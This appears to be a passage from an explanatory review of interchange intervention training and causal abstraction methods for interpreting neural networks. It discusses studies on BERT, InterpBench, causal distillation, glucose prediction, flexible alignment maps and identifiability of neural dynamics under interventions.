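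The third task, judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, shows most clearly that a model can be accurate without using the intended mechanism. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer language model. Training on extra examples made its ordinary answers almost perfect, but it rarely gave the right answer after a swap. Training on swaps made it almost perfect both with and without swaps, if they aligned the variable with layer 6 or later. In the image task, aligning layers close to the output didn't work. Where the variable is placed matters a lot, and the researchers had to find good locations by trial.

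### Parts of the network that nobody swaps

Interchange intervention training never changes the parts of the network that have no counterpart in the causal model, and those parts can still affect the answer. Suppose the causal model is 3x + 2, and the network adds up three units:

a = 3x, b = x + 1, c = 1 − x

Only unit a is aligned with the causal model. Units b and c add up to 2 on every input, so swapping in a from another run gives exactly the answer the causal model predicts. But swapping in b alone from a run with x = 6 changes the answer for x = 4 from 14 to 16, although b isn't supposed to matter.

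Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found this problem in trained transformers and added a second loss to prevent it:

L_strict = Σ ℓ( N(b; h_U ← h_U(s)), y_b ), summed over pairs of inputs

Here U is an unaligned part and y_b is the correct answer to the base input. Swapping U should not change the answer. They used this strict version to build 86 small transformers with known circuits, so that researchers can test whether circuit-finding methods identify the right ones. In the 16 models they studied closely, unaligned parts often had a large effect on the output under the ordinary version, and the strict version largely removed that effect.

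An unaligned part can still contribute a constant, which swapping leaves unchanged but zeroing removes. Zeroing unaligned parts did affect the strict models' answers, so Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely true, though they also note that zeroing is widely considered unreliable. Each model runs one algorithm, which makes keeping unaligned parts from affecting the answers much easier than it would be in a language model with thousands of uses.

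### Using a teacher as the causal model

Nobody can write down the full procedure that produces a language model's next word. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by using a larger network as the causal model. They made the same swap in a 12-layer BERT teacher and a smaller student, then trained the student to match the teacher's resulting output. Each update swapped one student layer and the matching teacher layers at 30% of the word positions. The baseline was ordinary distillation on the same text.

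| Student | Training | Perplexity (lower is better) | Language understanding | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | Ordinary | 29.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 |
| 3 layers | With swaps | 24.9 | 69.4 | 70.5 |
| 6 layers | Ordinary | 15.7 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| 6 layers | With swaps | 13.6 | 76.7 | 81.3 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts missing words, and the other columns are benchmark scores out of 100. The gains held up across 15 runs but are mostly one or two points. The gains of 1.77% and 2.46% in the paper's introduction look larger because they are relative improvements. The paper lists a jump in exact-match question answering from 26.04 to 58.7 for the smaller student. This is probably a copying error, because 26.04 and its spread of 0.93 also appear as a perplexity in the next row.

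These results measure performance, not whether the student and teacher agree after new swaps, so they don't show that the student works like the teacher. The main comparison also lacks a student with deliberately mismatched layers, which would show how much of the gain comes from correct alignment. Even a student that copied the teacher's mechanism perfectly would copy its faults too.

### When the causal model is a simplification

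Outside toy tasks, causal models are usually approximate. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) used a simulator of type 1 diabetes to train a small network that predicts blood glucose after breakfast. The network had 13 modules, one for each variable in the simulator, such as the glucose in the stomach or the insulin in the liver.

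The full simulator contains feedback loops, which their network couldn't represent. With the loops removed, training on swaps lowered the average prediction error at 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes. But this simplified simulator also generated the correct answers, so the causal model was right by construction. With the loops restored, none of the designs they tried improved on every measure at all four times.

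The researchers tested their models only on simulated patients and didn't check whether the differences were statistically significant. Their best model for the full simulator had larger errors than most published models, though those were tested on different patients. Its squared error at 120 minutes was 1,521, compared with 1,081 and 1,207 for two earlier models.

The loss can be broken down by variable, which helps developers see where the network follows the simulator least well. It was highest for glucose in the blood and nearby tissues. But Esponera and Cinà warn that the method will impose a wrong causal model just as readily as a right one. A low loss therefore shows only that the network follows the simulator, which may itself be wrong.

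### Can a flexible alignment fit anything?

In the experiments so far, researchers picked the aligned units before training. In a network that is already trained, they usually have to search for them. A common method learns a rotation of the hidden state that makes the swaps work best. This allows for a variable that is spread over many units.

A rotation can't represent every way of storing information, so it is tempting to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on flexibility, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

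- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list never ends.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network already gets the task right.

Roughly, each hidden state identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's output after a swap and select a hidden state that makes the network produce the same output. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

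The experiments drop the last assumption. The task was again to complete a sentence with the name that appears only once, and the causal model had one variable, the order of the names. An eight-layer map made nearly every swap work in Pythia language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. On a simpler task, flexible maps reached over 80% with an untrained network.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a high swap score as proof of a mechanism. It is less serious for interchange intervention training with fixed units, because there is no map that could produce the high score by itself. But the layers before and after the swap can still be arbitrarily complicated, so a high score doesn't show how the network carries out each step.

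The most common reply is to restrict the map to rotations. In the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, the rotation's score rose with the model's accuracy during training, as one would hope. But the score sometimes exceeded that accuracy, so even a rotation may have learned some of the task. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

Testing the map on new material is a better safeguard. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in its training data. Running the same search on an untrained network is another easy check, because a high score there can't reflect anything the network has learned.

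A restricted search can still be stricter than a readout. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used *pyvene*, a software library for running and training on interventions, to look for the gender of a name in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. A linear readout recovered it perfectly at almost every layer and position, but swaps along a single learned direction worked in far fewer places.

### Several explanations can pass

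Even without a flexible map, passing every swap may not identify a single mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An algorithm can do this by checking for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these use different intermediate variables.

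The network was small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to align them with the network that passed every swap, including perfect alignments for both algorithms. The median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two to five units, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one.

These networks are tiny, with four possible inputs, and a task that simple can't do much to distinguish between explanations. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least for up to four functions. That fits the multiplication example, where varied continuations force the network to keep distinctions it would discard if there were only one. Méloux and colleagues say it is up to those who think the problem disappears in large models to show why.

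They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts it leaves out, as the strict loss does in training. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Another response is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts what the network will do. That may be enough for an overseer if the predictions cover the situations that matter. A network trained on swaps has at least passed the tests for the algorithm its developers chose, though other algorithms may fit it too.

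### When interventions do identify the dynamics

Under stronger assumptions, interventions can determine a system's hidden dynamics almost completely. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, prove this for models fitted to brain recordings. Their model is

x(t+1) = m(t) ⊙ g(x(t)) + B u(t) + noise

where x is the hidden state, g is the transition rule and u is the stimulation, which B directs to particular variables. The mask m(t) is 0 for any variable the experimenter stimulates, which cuts it off from its past, and 1 for the rest. The recordings are a noisy function of x.

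Without interventions, the theorem identifies the hidden variables only up to mixing, so each variable in the fitted model could be a blend of several real ones. Suitable interventions undo the mixing and leave only the order, scale and zero point of each variable unknown. The main assumptions are:

- The recordings, without their noise, determine the whole hidden state.
- The noise in the hidden state is Gaussian and affects every direction.
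- An intervention completely overrides a variable's past.
- The hidden state can take any value, with or without interventions.
- For every pair of variables, some intervention changes one but not the other.

Two interventions can be enough to separate three variables. If one changes the first and second, and the other changes the second and third, then for every pair of variables, at least one intervention changes only one of them.

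The assumptions exclude the false matches described in the previous section. A queue of unrecorded units violates the first assumption, and a direction that activity never enters violates the fourth. But the assumptions are also hard to meet, because electrical stimulation may not fully override a neuron's past and the theorem assumes unlimited data.

In simulations, the fitted model's hidden states were nearly unrelated to the true ones without interventions, but matched them almost exactly when the number of interventions reached about 600. Varying the strength of the stimulation helped more than varying its timing. The usual measure of fit, how well a model reconstructs the recordings, stayed near its maximum even when the hidden states were wrong. How well the model predicted a whole trial from its starting state was a much better guide to whether they were right.

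Tolle and colleagues also fitted their model to recordings from one macaque and one person with epilepsy. For the person, its predicted responses to stimulation at a site left out of training had a correlation of 0.71 with the real responses, compared with 0.37 for a model with a linear transition rule. The site was only 3.5 millimetres from one used in training, and the theorem doesn't cover unseen sites. Nobody knows the true hidden states in either brain, so these results support the model's predictions but can't confirm that it found the mechanism.

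Some of the proof's assumptions are easier to meet in an artificial network, where researchers can record every unit and set it to any value. But the proof also relies on noise in the hidden states, which most artificial networks don't have. Researchers would have to add noise or find a different argument.
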